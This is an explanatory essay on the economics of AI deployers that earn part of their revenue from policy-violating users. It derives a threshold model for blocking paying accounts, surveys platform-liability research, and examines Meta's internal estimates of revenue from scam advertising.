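# When policy-violating users are a large share of revenue for AI deployers

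## What counts as violating revenue, and how much of AI use it is

Companies that sell access to AI systems earn some of their revenue from customers who break their usage rules. To enforce those rules, a company must pay for staff and software to find violators, and it loses the revenue from those it removes. How much a company will spend on enforcement as revenue from violators grows matters for AI safety because most risk management in the field is still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Older industries, including online advertising and gambling, have faced the same choice and left better records.

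Four parties have a stake in the decision. A model developer trains the model. A deployer offers an AI system to users or customers, whether or not it built the model. OpenAI is both with its chatbot ChatGPT, while a small firm that rents someone else's model and sells it as a companion app is only a deployer. The user makes the requests. Often there is also a third party who has no account and agreed to nothing, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger turns into a fake nude, or a pensioner who receives a fraudulent email that a chatbot drafted.

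A usage policy is the deployer's published list of forbidden uses, and policy-violating use is any use that breaks it, whether or not the use is illegal. Because companies write their own lists, the same erotic story can be a violation on one service and a paid feature on another, and a company can immediately reduce its violating use by permitting more uses. Counts of violations also leave out harmful but permitted use, which damages the user or other people without breaking the company's rules.

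Safety investment includes what a company spends on moderators, software that scans requests, and training models to refuse prohibited uses. It also includes the sales the company loses by blocking accounts and withholding features. These lost sales rarely appear in a budget, though they can easily exceed the spending. A company that doubles its moderation staff but tells them to leave its best customers alone spends more without preventing much prohibited use.

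### How a violator becomes income

Deployers earn money in four main ways, and the value of a violator to the company differs under each. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so heavy use, prohibited or not, reduces the company's profit. Under pay-per-use pricing, the company charges by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than an English word, so its income grows with every request. A violator who uses the service heavily then brings in more revenue than a rule-abiding user who logs in twice a week.

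Advertising revenue can come from showing ads to users who break the rules or from selling ad space to advertisers who break them. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT now carries ads, but only on its Free and Go plans.

Finally, a company can take a cut of other firms' sales. OpenRouter does this as a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models from many developers. Asplund (2026), in *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy*, put its annualized revenue in May 2025 at $5 million on $100 million of sales, or about 5%. Such a company earns a little from each prohibited request without having to run the model.

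Every extra use of AI consumes computing power, which sets AI apart from most online businesses and matters for enforcement. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the average request from customers whose traffic looks like a person typing contained about 3,500 tokens, and that in early November such customers paid about $0.41 per million tokens. At that price, an average request costs the customer roughly a seventh of a cent. The computing itself may cost less, but these prices suggest that a free user who sends a thousand prohibited requests uses something like a dollar's worth of service.

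Blocking a free user who sends a thousand violating requests saves the company money, but blocking a subscriber or pay-per-use customer who sends the same requests costs it whatever margin it was making on that customer. How a deployer treats paying violators is therefore a better test of its priorities than how strict it is with free accounts.

Advertising makes it harder to separate free use from use that earns revenue, because free users who see advertisements also bring in money. According to Rijo, about three-quarters of requests on ChatGPT's Free plan in September 2026 were unrelated to work. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) suggests that the shift toward personal use could help OpenAI's young advertising business. If so, OpenAI has a growing financial interest in the kind of conversation where companionship and role play occur.

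### Whom the violator harms

It helps to sort violators by who bears the damage, since a company's own incentive to act depends on it.

Some violators, such as scammers and people who make sexual images of someone without consent, harm other people. The deployer collects revenue from these violators, and because the victims are usually not its customers, the harm affects it only later and indirectly, through fines, lawsuits or users who leave in disgust.

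Other users harm themselves. The standard example is a gambler who loses the rent money, and a newer one is a person in a mental health crisis who spends whole nights talking to a chatbot. Such users may or may not be breaking a rule, such as an age limit or a ban on self-harm content. Where a company's income rises with use, the people in the worst trouble can be among its most profitable customers, and they are unlikely to complain.

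Some violators harm the company itself, for example by paying with stolen cards or reselling one subscription to fifty people. Businesses have reason to stop them even without regulation, so a deployer's vigorous enforcement against payment fraud is poor evidence of how it will treat a scammer who pays with a valid card.

### A share of what?

The violating share is the share of a company's revenue that comes from policy-violating use. People also quote it as a share of traffic or users, often without saying which, and the three numbers can differ widely. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 pay $20 a month and the rest pay nothing. Thirty of the paying users break the rules, and each sends ten times as many messages as an ordinary user. Violators then account for 3% of users, about 24% of traffic and 30% of revenue.

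Gaps of this size appear in real data. In November 2026, customers running AI agents (programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task) accounted for 79% of tokens on OpenRouter, 54% of spending and 21% of requests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, processed 73% of tokens in one week of that month, but closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

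Revenue is a good measure for deciding whether to enforce a policy, and profit is a better one, but almost no one discloses profit. Public figures also come in different units. The 10.1% in Meta's leaked documents is a share of revenue, while the best-known figure for xAI's chatbot Grok is an estimate of traffic, so the two can't be compared without some conversion.

### What people do with ChatGPT

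For general AI services, the most detailed public evidence concerns ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it. OpenAI published the work with economists from Harvard and Duke. To protect privacy, a language model sorted a sample of messages by topic, following written instructions, and no person read the messages. The sample was 1.5 million chats, according to BGR's *What Do People Use ChatGPT For?*

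Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Few messages involved companionship, despite its frequent press coverage. The United Nations University cites 1.9% of messages for relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% for games and role play. According to BGR, that 0.4% includes chats in which the user may have been treating the AI as a girlfriend. A co-author, writing in the newsletter Forklightning, contrasted these numbers with a magazine article that had named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. The article based its ranking on posts in online forums, where people mostly write about what they find remarkable.

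UNU puts ChatGPT's traffic at over 2.5 billion messages a day, so even 0.4% of that is about ten million messages a day.

OpenAI has since turned the 2025 study into a regular data series called Signals, last updated on October 26, 2026. Rijo (2026) analyzed all 24 of its files in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. The series covers one million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026, which OpenAI classifies with the same instructions as in that study. Work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% over the period. Requests for images and other media, which include requests for fake nudes of real people, rose from 2.0% to 8.8%.

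These data give limited information about violations because they record a message's topic, not whether it broke a rule. A phishing email counts as writing, just as a cover letter does. OpenAI also excludes business accounts, users under 18, and anyone who deleted their account or refused to let OpenAI train on their data. People who knowingly break the rules have more reason than most to refuse, so the sample probably contains too few violators, and outsiders can't tell how many are missing.

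An independent study, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), suggests that companion use is growing from a low base. In their own conversations, participants used the chatbot as a companion less often than as an assistant, but gradually more over time. The study classed 43.3% of the companion conversations as role play and 24.3% as concerning mental health. A good deal of companion use is therefore close to the category in which people may be harming themselves without breaking any rule.

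### What passes through OpenRouter

Usage looks different on a platform where customers can pick their model. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that had passed through OpenRouter. The researchers worked from metadata such as timing, model and token counts, and never saw the text. For topics, they used labels that OpenRouter produces for about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who agree to this in return for a discount. A Google classifier assigns each label from at most the first 1,000 characters of the prompt.

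Role play accounted for about 52% of the tokens on OpenRouter's open-weight models, and programming, the next largest use, for 15 to 20%. Open-weight models carried around a third of the platform's traffic in late 2025, so role play on them alone made up about a sixth of the total. Of all role-play tokens, 15.4% had the label "Adult", while nearly 60% fell under role-playing games. If the adult proportion was the same on open-weight models, about 8% of their tokens were openly sexual. The true number may be higher, because role-play prompts often open with a description of the character and the setting, and a classifier that stops after 1,000 characters would miss a story that turns sexual later.

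The mix of uses varied widely by developer. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's Claude models, and role play made up very little. For the Chinese developer DeepSeek, role play, casual chat and entertainment often exceeded two-thirds of use. Proprietary models handled about 70% of role-play tokens in May 2025 but only 42% by late in the year. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract this traffic partly because their content filters are looser. That is plausible, and it would mean that strict rules at one company send users to another. But open models are also cheaper, and the study's data cannot separate the two explanations.

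Role play is also cheap per token. Its volume nearly matched that of programming, but customers paid at most about the platform's median price of $0.73 per million tokens for it, and far more for technology questions, so its share of revenue must have been smaller than its share of traffic. The traffic figure also looks dated in light of the 2026 edition of the study. OpenRouter's volume rose 25-fold in a year, mostly through agents, leaving only about a fifth of all tokens for other uses. Role play by people could therefore have grown a great deal and still lost most of its share.

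The gap between role play's 0.4% share on ChatGPT and its 52% share on OpenRouter's open-weight models is partly due to units. The ChatGPT study counts messages, while the OpenRouter study counts tokens, which add up quickly in long role-play sessions because each turn resends the history. Most of the gap surely reflects who the customers are. Neither number measures violations, since many deployers permit role play and some permit sexual content between consenting adult characters. Most of this traffic may break no rule. Bengio and colleagues find that cases of clearly harmful use, such as scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, are well documented, but systematic data on their prevalence is limited.

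Better numbers exist for particular companies, and six cases cover most of the range. Meta earned about a tenth of its revenue from scam advertising, by its own internal estimate. Online gambling firms draw much of their income from a small group of heavy losers, usually within the rules. Adult content platforms had to change under pressure from the card networks that process their payments. Grok came to depend on sexual content after xAI loosened its limits. "Nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, earn nearly all their money from uses that their suppliers prohibit. The sixth case is AI companies that gave up users or sales to enforce their rules.

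## A simple model of the decision to block a paying user

A deployer rarely knows for certain that a paying account is breaking its rules. Software flags the account, a reviewer may look at it, and the result is a probability that it is breaking the rules. The company then has to choose its enforcement threshold, the probability above which it blocks an account. The dollar figures that follow are illustrative and describe no real company.

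### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an account is violating with probability p. If the company keeps the account, it earns a margin r, the revenue it expects over the account's remaining life minus the cost of serving it. If the account is violating, the company also pays a borne cost D, the part of the harm that falls on the company through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Keeping the account is therefore worth r − pD on average.

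If the company blocks the account, it earns nothing from it. With probability 1 − p the block is wrongful, meaning the customer was innocent, and the company loses goodwill worth g through complaints and bad reviews. The expected value of blocking is therefore −(1 − p)g.

Blocking is the better choice when −(1 − p)g is larger than r − pD. Collecting the terms in p gives p(D + g) > r + g, so the company blocks when p exceeds

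p* = (r + g)/(D + g)

A wrongful block costs the company r + g, and keeping a violator costs it D − r. The threshold is the first cost divided by the sum of the two. The same ratio applies to any yes-or-no decision in which the two possible mistakes have different costs, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* covers the general case.

Suppose r = $100 and g = $50. If a violator costs the company $1,000, the threshold is 150/1,050, or about 14%, so the company blocks on fairly weak suspicion. If a violator costs it $108, the threshold is 95%, the level that Meta's internal documents give for suspected scam advertisers. A 95% threshold therefore implies that the company expects to lose only slightly more from a violator than it earns. This inference hardly depends on goodwill, since raising g to $1,000 raises the implied cost to the company only to about $158.

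Once D falls to r or below, the threshold reaches 100%, and the company does best to keep an account it knows is violating. This can happen even when the harm is large. If a fraudster does $10,000 of damage and there is a 1% chance that the company has to pay for it, the borne cost is $100, equal to the margin. If the company had to bear all $10,000, its threshold would be 1.5%.

Companies also have milder options, such as asking a suspicious user for identification. Suppose a check costs $10 of goodwill when the user is innocent and always exposes a violator. At a borne cost of $250, the threshold for blocking outright is 50%, but the check pays for itself once p passes about 6%. Fear of wrongful blocks may justify blocking only when nearly certain, but it doesn't explain why a company would skip cheap checks. A borne cost below the margin does explain it, because the company then gains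 nothing by identifying violators.

### Where the violating share enters

If each violator costs the company a fixed D, the company should apply the same threshold whether violators bring in 1% of its revenue or 40%, because the formula contains no term for that share.

A larger share of violators can even lead to more blocking, because it makes a flagged account more likely to be a violator. Suppose the company's software flags 80% of violating accounts and 2% of innocent ones, and the threshold for blocking is 50%. If 1% of accounts are violating, a flagged account has only a 29% chance of being a violator, and the company leaves it alone. If 20% are violating, the chance is 91%, and the company blocks the account. Better detection software is also worth more to a company with more violators to catch, as long as each violator loses it money.

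The share matters when the company's total cost is capped. Suppose the company expects to pay at most $6 million for all violations on its service, however many there are. The cost per violator is then at most $6 million divided by the number of violators.

| Violating accounts | Borne cost per violator | Enforcement threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $600 | 23% |
| 20,000 | $300 | 43% |
| 50,000 | $120 | 88% |
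| 100,000 | $60 | none: the company keeps even certain violators |

In the last row, removing 100,000 violators would cost the company $10 million in margin and save it $6 million. This can happen when the law limits fines, the regulator has a small staff, or victims seldom sue.

Dividing the total evenly suits a company that is choosing one policy for all its accounts. A manager who decides account by account has even less reason to act. Suppose sanctions are $600 per violator up to a limit of $6 million, which is reached at 10,000 violators, and the company has 30,000. Removing all of them would save $6 million and cost $3 million. But the first 20,000 removals would cost $2 million and save nothing, because the company would still owe the full $6 million. Stopping there would be the worst choice, yet a company that judged the clean-up by its early results would conclude that enforcement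 loses money.

### Slower effects of a large share

Part of the borne cost is the revenue lost when violators drive away honest customers, and a company with a large violating share has fewer honest customers to lose. Suppose it has 100,000 paying accounts worth $100 each, and every violator it keeps drives away one in every 50,000 honest customers. If 10% of the accounts are violating, each violator drives away 1.8 honest customers, so D is $180 and the threshold is 65%. If 60% are violating, D is $80 and the company blocks no one. The effect reinforces itself, because each honest customer who leaves lowers the cost of tolerating the next violator.

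Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, give the extreme case of an online marketplace that earns most of its revenue from cheap goods that infringe other firms' trademarks. If buyers are happy with the goods, expelling the sellers may cost the marketplace too much. They add that customers' threats to leave matter little when the customers are locked in, for example because their friends all use the same service. Chatbot users are less locked in because they can switch without persuading anyone else to move, although a user with months of saved conversations may hesitate.

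A large violating share can also affect blocking decisions through revenue forecasts. Once a company has budgeted for violators' payments, blocking them causes a shortfall against a target on which managers' bonuses or the share price may depend. A manager facing that shortfall acts as if r were higher than it is. If missing the forecast adds $40 to the perceived loss per account, a 50% threshold rises to 63%. This pressure grows with the violating share, because the shortfall from a small share is within ordinary forecasting error.

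The last effect is on the product. Companies test new features by measuring whether people use the service more, and heavy users count for more in these tests. If violators are the heavy users, the features a company keeps will tend to suit them, even if no one decided to serve violators.

There is some experimental evidence for a related effect on social media. In *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks. The experiment had 742 participants, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). People who saw less toxicity also saw fewer advertisements and spent less time on the sites. A company that tuned its feed purely for time spent would therefore tend to show more toxic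 posts, including to people who never write them. Because the experiment studied public feeds, it supports the general mechanism but doesn't provide an estimate for chatbots.

### When moderation pays for itself

Some companies have a reason to remove violators even without the threat of sanctions, because other customers dislike them. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) models this case. Its users differ in how extreme their posts are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone enjoys posting, and extreme users enjoy it most. Everyone also enjoys reading, up to a maximum value v, but dislikes posts more extreme than their own. The platform picks a cut-off and removes every post above it, which drives out the users who wrote those posts and draws in milder users who would otherwise stay away.

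The platform moderates only if users care enough about reading compared with posting. A platform that earns a fixed advertising income per user wants as many users as possible, so it sets the cut-off at √(2v). A platform that charges a subscription can charge more for a more pleasant service, so if it moderates, it does so more strictly, at √(2v/3). With v = 0.25, the advertising platform keeps the mildest 71% of users and the subscription platform the mildest 41%. But the subscription platform is more likely not to moderate at all, because its fee has already screened out many of the mild users whom moderation would please.

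Liu and colleagues then let the filter make mistakes. It removes a post it should remove with probability ½ + k, and a post it should keep with probability ½ − k, where k measures accuracy. A subscription platform always gains from a better filter, because it attracts more subscribers and can charge them more. An advertising platform may prefer a worse filter, even if the better one is free, when users don't much mind having a post deleted. Some extreme users then stay despite a filter that catches only some of their posts, most of the mild users stay too, and advertisers pay the same for both. An advertising-funded company that blames its poor enforcement on immature technology may therefore have chosen, for business reasons, not to improve that technology.

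A check of the first part of the model against the published rules of 103 social media sites found only two that did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Sites that relied on advertising tended to have looser rules. This evidence is presented as preliminary, and it covers written policies, not how strictly sites enforce them. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) also finds that advertising is the riskier source of income. In its model, an advertising platform can profit from content that harms users if the content keeps them on the site longer. Subscription removes this incentive, since harmed users will pay less, except where users stay because other people are on the site.

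Both results depend on the paying customers disliking the harmful material. Social media users see each other's posts, whereas most conversations with a chatbot are private. If one subscriber uses the chatbot to write phishing emails, other subscribers' experience is unchanged, so blocking that subscriber doesn't make the product better for them. If the subscriber is paying *for* the forbidden output, subscription revenue also gives the company a reason to be lax, since a stricter product is worth less to that customer. The advantage of subscription in these models therefore doesn't carry over to a service whose subscribers pay for forbidden output.

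### Safety that business customers pay for

A different argument for optimism applies to companies that sell AI to other businesses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. In one example, travel agencies use the model as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies would therefore pay for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to build one even though accidents cost it nothing directly.

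The game has four steps. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, each firm bargains with the provider over a fee, each firm decides how much further training to do with its own data, and the firms then choose how much to produce. A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/N^β

where N is the total amount of useful safety data, a is the cost that no amount of training removes, b measures how costly accidents are, and β is how quickly they become rarer as data accumulates. Each firm has a target for N and buys only the training that the provider has not already done. The target rises with b and falls with the price of data. With β = 1 it grows with the square root of b, so accidents that cost four times as much lead to twice as much safety data.

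Competition generally leads firms to train more than would maximize their joint profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. But competition also reduces profits, and Tsoy finds that each firm's target falls as the number of rivals grows. The provider may train less than would be best for the industry, because its training helps every firm but bargaining leaves it only part of the gain. It invests more if it charges a flat subscription than if it charges by the token, since per-token fees discourage firms from using the model.

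Tsoy also considers what happens if the law makes the provider liable. If legislators move part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, safety investment and profits stay the same, because the provider raises its fees to pass the cost back to the firms, which would have paid it anyway. Adding to the existing liability makes accidents more expensive, which encourages training, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which discourages training. Training increases overall if it can prevent most of the accidents that the law punishes.

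### When the customer wants the forbidden output

Tsoy's list of safety properties includes refusing to help with misconduct, so his model is supposed to cover misuse as well as error, but its assumptions fit error better. It assumes that more safety training never makes an AI less useful, because firms have already chosen their preferred balance of safety and usefulness and more data only brings the AI closer to it. This is reasonable for a travel agency. A firm that sells fake nudes, however, prefers an AI that complies with requests for them, so more training toward its preferred balance makes the AI more compliant.

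If safety instead means refusing forbidden requests, b can become negative. For the travel agency, b is positive because every accident costs money. For the fake-nude seller, each forbidden request the model fulfills is a sale, so b is negative unless the expected penalties exceed the income. When b is negative, the firm's best amount of safety training is zero. The provider's best choice also drops to the minimum, because a stricter model would be worth less to this customer and earn a lower fee.

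Most providers serve both honest firms and violators, so the violating share matters again. Tsoy's appendix on unequal firms adds up the value of safety to each firm, weighted by its output. Suppose a given improvement in safety is worth $2 per unit of output to honest firms and costs violators $6. Its average value is $2 per unit with no violators, 40 cents if violators account for 20% of output, and zero if they account for 25%. This example goes beyond Tsoy's analysis, which assumes that accident costs are small relative to profits. That may be false of a firm whose whole product is forbidden. A provider could also sell a strict version to one group and a loose one to the other, in which case the honest customers would protect only themselves.

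The effect of competition also reverses, because firms that compete for customers who want forbidden output gain sales by being more permissive. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory test scenarios for AI systems, includes an invented case with two rival developers. If one enforces strict safeguards while the other quietly loosens its own, most of the high-paying malicious users move to the lax developer. The strict developer loses their money, and the global risk stays high. Each developer does better by loosening its safeguards, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had been strict. This movement of blocked users to a laxer rival, called displacement, also weakens the moral case for acting alone, because a company that expects all its violators to switch to a rival may conclude that blocking them helps nobody.

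The provider still passes liability on in its fees, but the effect is different here. In Tsoy's neutral case, customers were already paying for the harm. An anonymous app operator abroad may never pay for it, so making the provider liable adds a cost that no one paid before. If the provider can identify the violators, it can charge them the full amount, and many will leave. If it can't, it spreads the charge over all customers. For example, when 10% of customers are violators and each creates $10 of liability, a uniform fee rises by only $1, and a violator who gains $6 from the service will still pay it.

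### Making the company pay

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) shows when a higher price is enough to keep out harmful customers and when a company has to look for them. In the model, a platform charges firms for access to its users. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction than honest firms do, but the damage they cause exceeds that gain. The platform can raise its price or spend money on audits that detect and block harmful firms. The same analysis holds when the victims are bystanders, as they are for much AI misuse.

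Suppose a harmful firm gains $12 from an interaction and causes a $30 injury half the time, while an honest firm gains $10 and causes the injury a tenth of the time. If victims can collect nothing from either firm, the harmful firm can outbid the honest one, and any price high enough to deter the harmful firm also deters the honest one. The platform charges $10 and admits both. If the platform isn't liable either, it earns $10 from every harmful firm it keeps, so it doesn't audit. It starts to audit only when its own expected damages from a harmful firm exceed the price, which corresponds to D > r in the formula above. Beyond that point, it audits more as the share of harmful firms rises.

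When victims can recover some damages from the firms, the effect of the share reverses, and a larger share of harmful firms makes the platform less likely to exclude them. Suppose victims can collect $10 per injury. After expected damages, a harmful firm will pay up to $7 for access and an honest one up to $9. The platform can now keep harmful firms out by charging $9, but it loses their business. If 10% of firms are harmful, charging $9 brings in $8.10 per firm in the market, against $7 from admitting everyone, so the platform excludes the harmful firms. If 30% are harmful, charging $9 brings in only $6.30, so the platform charges $7 and admits them. Hua and Spier prove more generally that the more harmful firms there are, the more the firms themselves must owe before a platform exempt from liability will choose to exclude them.

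They also show that making the platform pay for all the remaining harm can lead it to spend too much on audits, because it ignores what the blocked firms lose. In the first example, the best rule charges it $26 of each $30 injury. This conclusion depends on counting a harmful firm's gains as a benefit to society, which is standard in economics but hard to accept when the gain comes from fraud. Two extensions point toward higher liability. Wrongful blocks weaken the platform's incentive to audit, since it loses revenue from each honest firm it excludes. A platform that can charge suspected firms more also has a stronger motive to keep them. In the threshold formula, raising r from $100 to $150 for suspects lifts a 50% threshold to 67%.

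Liability matters less where users can protect themselves. On a shopping site, buyers who expect dangerous goods pay less, which reduces the platform's revenue. Hua and Spier find that liability is unnecessary if buyers understand the whole risk and can see how carefully the platform checks its sellers. This reasoning doesn't apply to the victims of most malicious AI use, such as a person whose photograph is stolen, because they aren't the ones buying the product. It may apply to some users who harm themselves, but Hua and Spier's examples of people who underestimate such risks include children and anyone who acts on impulse.

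Liability also has side effects. Lefouili and Madio expect liable platforms to raise their fees. Some may also ask users for identification or collect more of their data, and small platforms may close. *Platform Liability and Innovation*, by Madio, Lefouili and Jeon, shows that making a marketplace liable for counterfeits can reduce innovation by the brands it is meant to protect, if the marketplace raises its commission to pay for screening. In the model in Zennyo (2023), *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, a platform that can choose how to split liability with its sellers chooses to bear none. Forcing it to bear some can help or hurt consumers, and is more likely to help when the platform faces competition.

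## Meta's scam advertising: about a tenth of revenue

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns almost all its money from advertising. Its rules forbid ads for scams, illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products, and its staff call the income from such ads "violating revenue". In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series on internal Meta documents about that income. The articles won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints them.

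Employees in Meta's finance, legal, lobbying, engineering and safety teams wrote the documents for colleagues over about four years, so they are good evidence of which figures managers had and which limits teams worked under. They are weaker evidence of why executives made their decisions, because many are staff notes that record a decision without its reasons. Outsiders also can't tell what the leakers left out. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents give "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams", and he offered a different reading of several points.

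### How much of the revenue broke the rules

Late in 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Staff estimated that a narrower category, "higher risk" scam ads with clear signs of fraud, was shown 15 billion times a day and brought in about $7 billion a year, roughly 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion.

The two numbers imply that Meta earns about an eighth of a cent each time it shows such an ad. At that price, a scammer who takes $1,000 from one victim can pay for nearly 800,000 showings. Meta's income from scam ads is therefore a poor guide to the damage they do. In May 2025 its safety staff estimated that its platforms played a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) links that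 share to more than $50 billion in consumer losses. The staff's estimate includes scams that spread through free posts and private messages, which bring Meta no advertising revenue.

Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta had later found that it included many legitimate ads and that the true number was lower, but he declined to give an updated figure. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports a statement that fraud accounts for less than 10% of revenue, which is consistent with a figure as high as 9.9%. The estimate may well be too high, but Meta's executives used it as the starting point for their reduction targets, so they evidently thought it good enough for planning.

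The 10.1% figure may also be too low as a measure of harm, because it leaves out harmful ads that Meta's rules permit. In late 2024 police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its rules. The rest, according to an internal presentation, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included offers of 80% off a designer brand and ads for fake concert tickets.

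### Which scams Meta chased first

In 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem, a matter of bad user experience, and told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands. According to a document from that year, such scams could upset public figures and advertisers and so reduce engagement and revenue. This priority fits the idea of borne cost, since Meta put scams that could hurt its own business ahead of those that hurt only ordinary users.

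Layoffs then reduced Meta's already limited enforcement. By early 2023 it had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. It was also putting so much computing power into virtual reality and AI that it told safety staff to limit their own use and "keep the lights on". Stone said Meta has since greatly increased the number of people working on scam ads.

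Meta's software helped scammers find victims. It selects ads according to a user's interests, so a person who clicks on one scam ad is likely to see more. Meta's AI tools also helped write ads. When the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz placed test ads asking whether viewers wanted a 10% weekly return, a Meta feature called Advantage+ offered ten AI-generated variants. One was aimed at readers tired of living paycheck to paycheck and promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Horwitz declined the variants, partly because Reuters forbids its reporters to make false statements. Here Meta is the AI deployer, and the advertiser is the user who breaks the rules.

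### The 95% rule and penalty bids

Before an ad runs, Meta's software estimates the probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. Under the threshold formula, a company sets a threshold this high when a violator costs the company only slightly more than the violator brings in.

Below 95% certainty, a likely scammer can keep advertising but has to pay more. Meta introduced this surcharge in 2024, and its staff called it "penalty bids". It works through the auction where advertisers compete for each space in a user's feed. In a simplified version, the highest bidder wins and pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose an honest shop bids $6 for a thousand showings and a suspected scammer bids $12. Without a penalty, the scammer wins and pays $6.

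Now suppose Meta counts a suspect's bid at two-thirds of its value. The scammer's $12 counts as $8 and still wins, but the scammer must pay $9 to match the shop's $6, so Meta earns $3 more than it would without the surcharge. If the scammer had bid only $8, the bid would count as $5.33 and lose. The shop would then get the space for $5.33, and Meta would earn 67 cents less than it would without the surcharge. The surcharge can raise or lower Meta's revenue, depending on how many suspects drop out.

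Stone said the surcharge was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said that in tests after the launch, scam reports fell and overall advertising revenue fell slightly. If so, the surcharge did not make money for Meta overall, which is evidence against the harshest interpretation, that Meta used it to profit from fraud. A surcharge is also a reasonable way to treat an advertiser who is 60% likely to be a scammer, because it harms an innocent business less than a ban would.

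But a surcharge drives out the least profitable scams and leaves those that take the most from each victim, since they can afford it. It also raises what Meta earns from each suspect who stays, which gives Meta more reason to keep them, as Hua and Spier's model predicts. In 2024, for example, Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, then one of its 200 largest advertisers worldwide, broke its rules on deceptive practices. Meta charged the company more and kept it as a customer, but told Reuters that it later cut ties. Reuters went to the company's listed address and found a residential street in a mountain town, where the address did not exist.

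### Strikes and the revenue limit

Meta also counts strikes against advertisers. According to a 2024 document, Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Other documents describe "High Value Accounts" that could collect more than 500 strikes without losing access. Part of the difference may be justified, because an advertiser that runs 50,000 ads will collect more strikes than one that runs 500, even if both break the rules equally often, and a mistaken ban on a large customer costs more. But a scammer who spends a hundred times as much presumably reaches more victims. If Meta had to pay for that harm, its costs would rise with the scammer's spending, and large accounts would not merit extra leniency. The four largest fraudulent campaigns that Reuters describes had brought in $67 million a month before Meta removed them in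 2025.

In the first half of 2025, according to a February document, the team that vetted questionable advertisers also could not, as a whole, take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge urged caution and cited "specific revenue guardrails". Stone said the number came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

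The limit counted revenue lost from blocking scam ads as well as from blocking harmless ads by mistake. A cap on wrongful blocks alone would have protected honest advertisers, but under this one, even a team that made no mistakes would have had to stop at $135 million in lost revenue.

The limit was tighter if "cost" meant the full price of every blocked ad rather than Meta's net loss. When Meta removes a scam ad, it doesn't lose the full price, because the space goes to the next bidder. In the simplified auction, if Meta blocks a scammer who would have paid $6 and a third bidder offers $5, the shop wins the space for $5 and Meta loses $1. At that ratio, a net loss of $135 million would allow the team to remove about $810 million of scam advertising, nearly a quarter of the $3.5 billion that Meta earned from the highest-risk ads in six months. If "cost" meant the full price, the team could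 remove only about 4% of that advertising. Either way, the team could not have removed most of the ads that Meta's staff considered clearly suspicious.

Meta would lose much less than $16 billion a year if every prohibited ad vanished, because honest advertisers would buy much of the freed space, though they would pay somewhat less with fewer rivals in the auction. Meta says in its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that its efforts against illicit ads reduce revenue and may do so materially in the future.

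### The planned decline

In October 2024 executives presented Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with an approach they called moderate. Meta would concentrate on countries where it expected regulators to act soon, and would reduce the violating share of revenue from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. According to a 2025 document, the pace was gradual because an abrupt drop in violating revenue could upset the company's business projections, which is the forecast effect described earlier.

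Meta's revenue from violators may not fall even if their share does, because its total revenue is growing fast. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) puts revenue for 2025 at more than $200 billion. The table applies Meta's targets to that number and assumes, for illustration, that revenue keeps growing about 22% a year.

| Year | Violating share | Total revenue | Violating revenue |
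|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.1% (estimate) | $164.5 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | 7.3% (target) | $200 billion | $14.6 billion |
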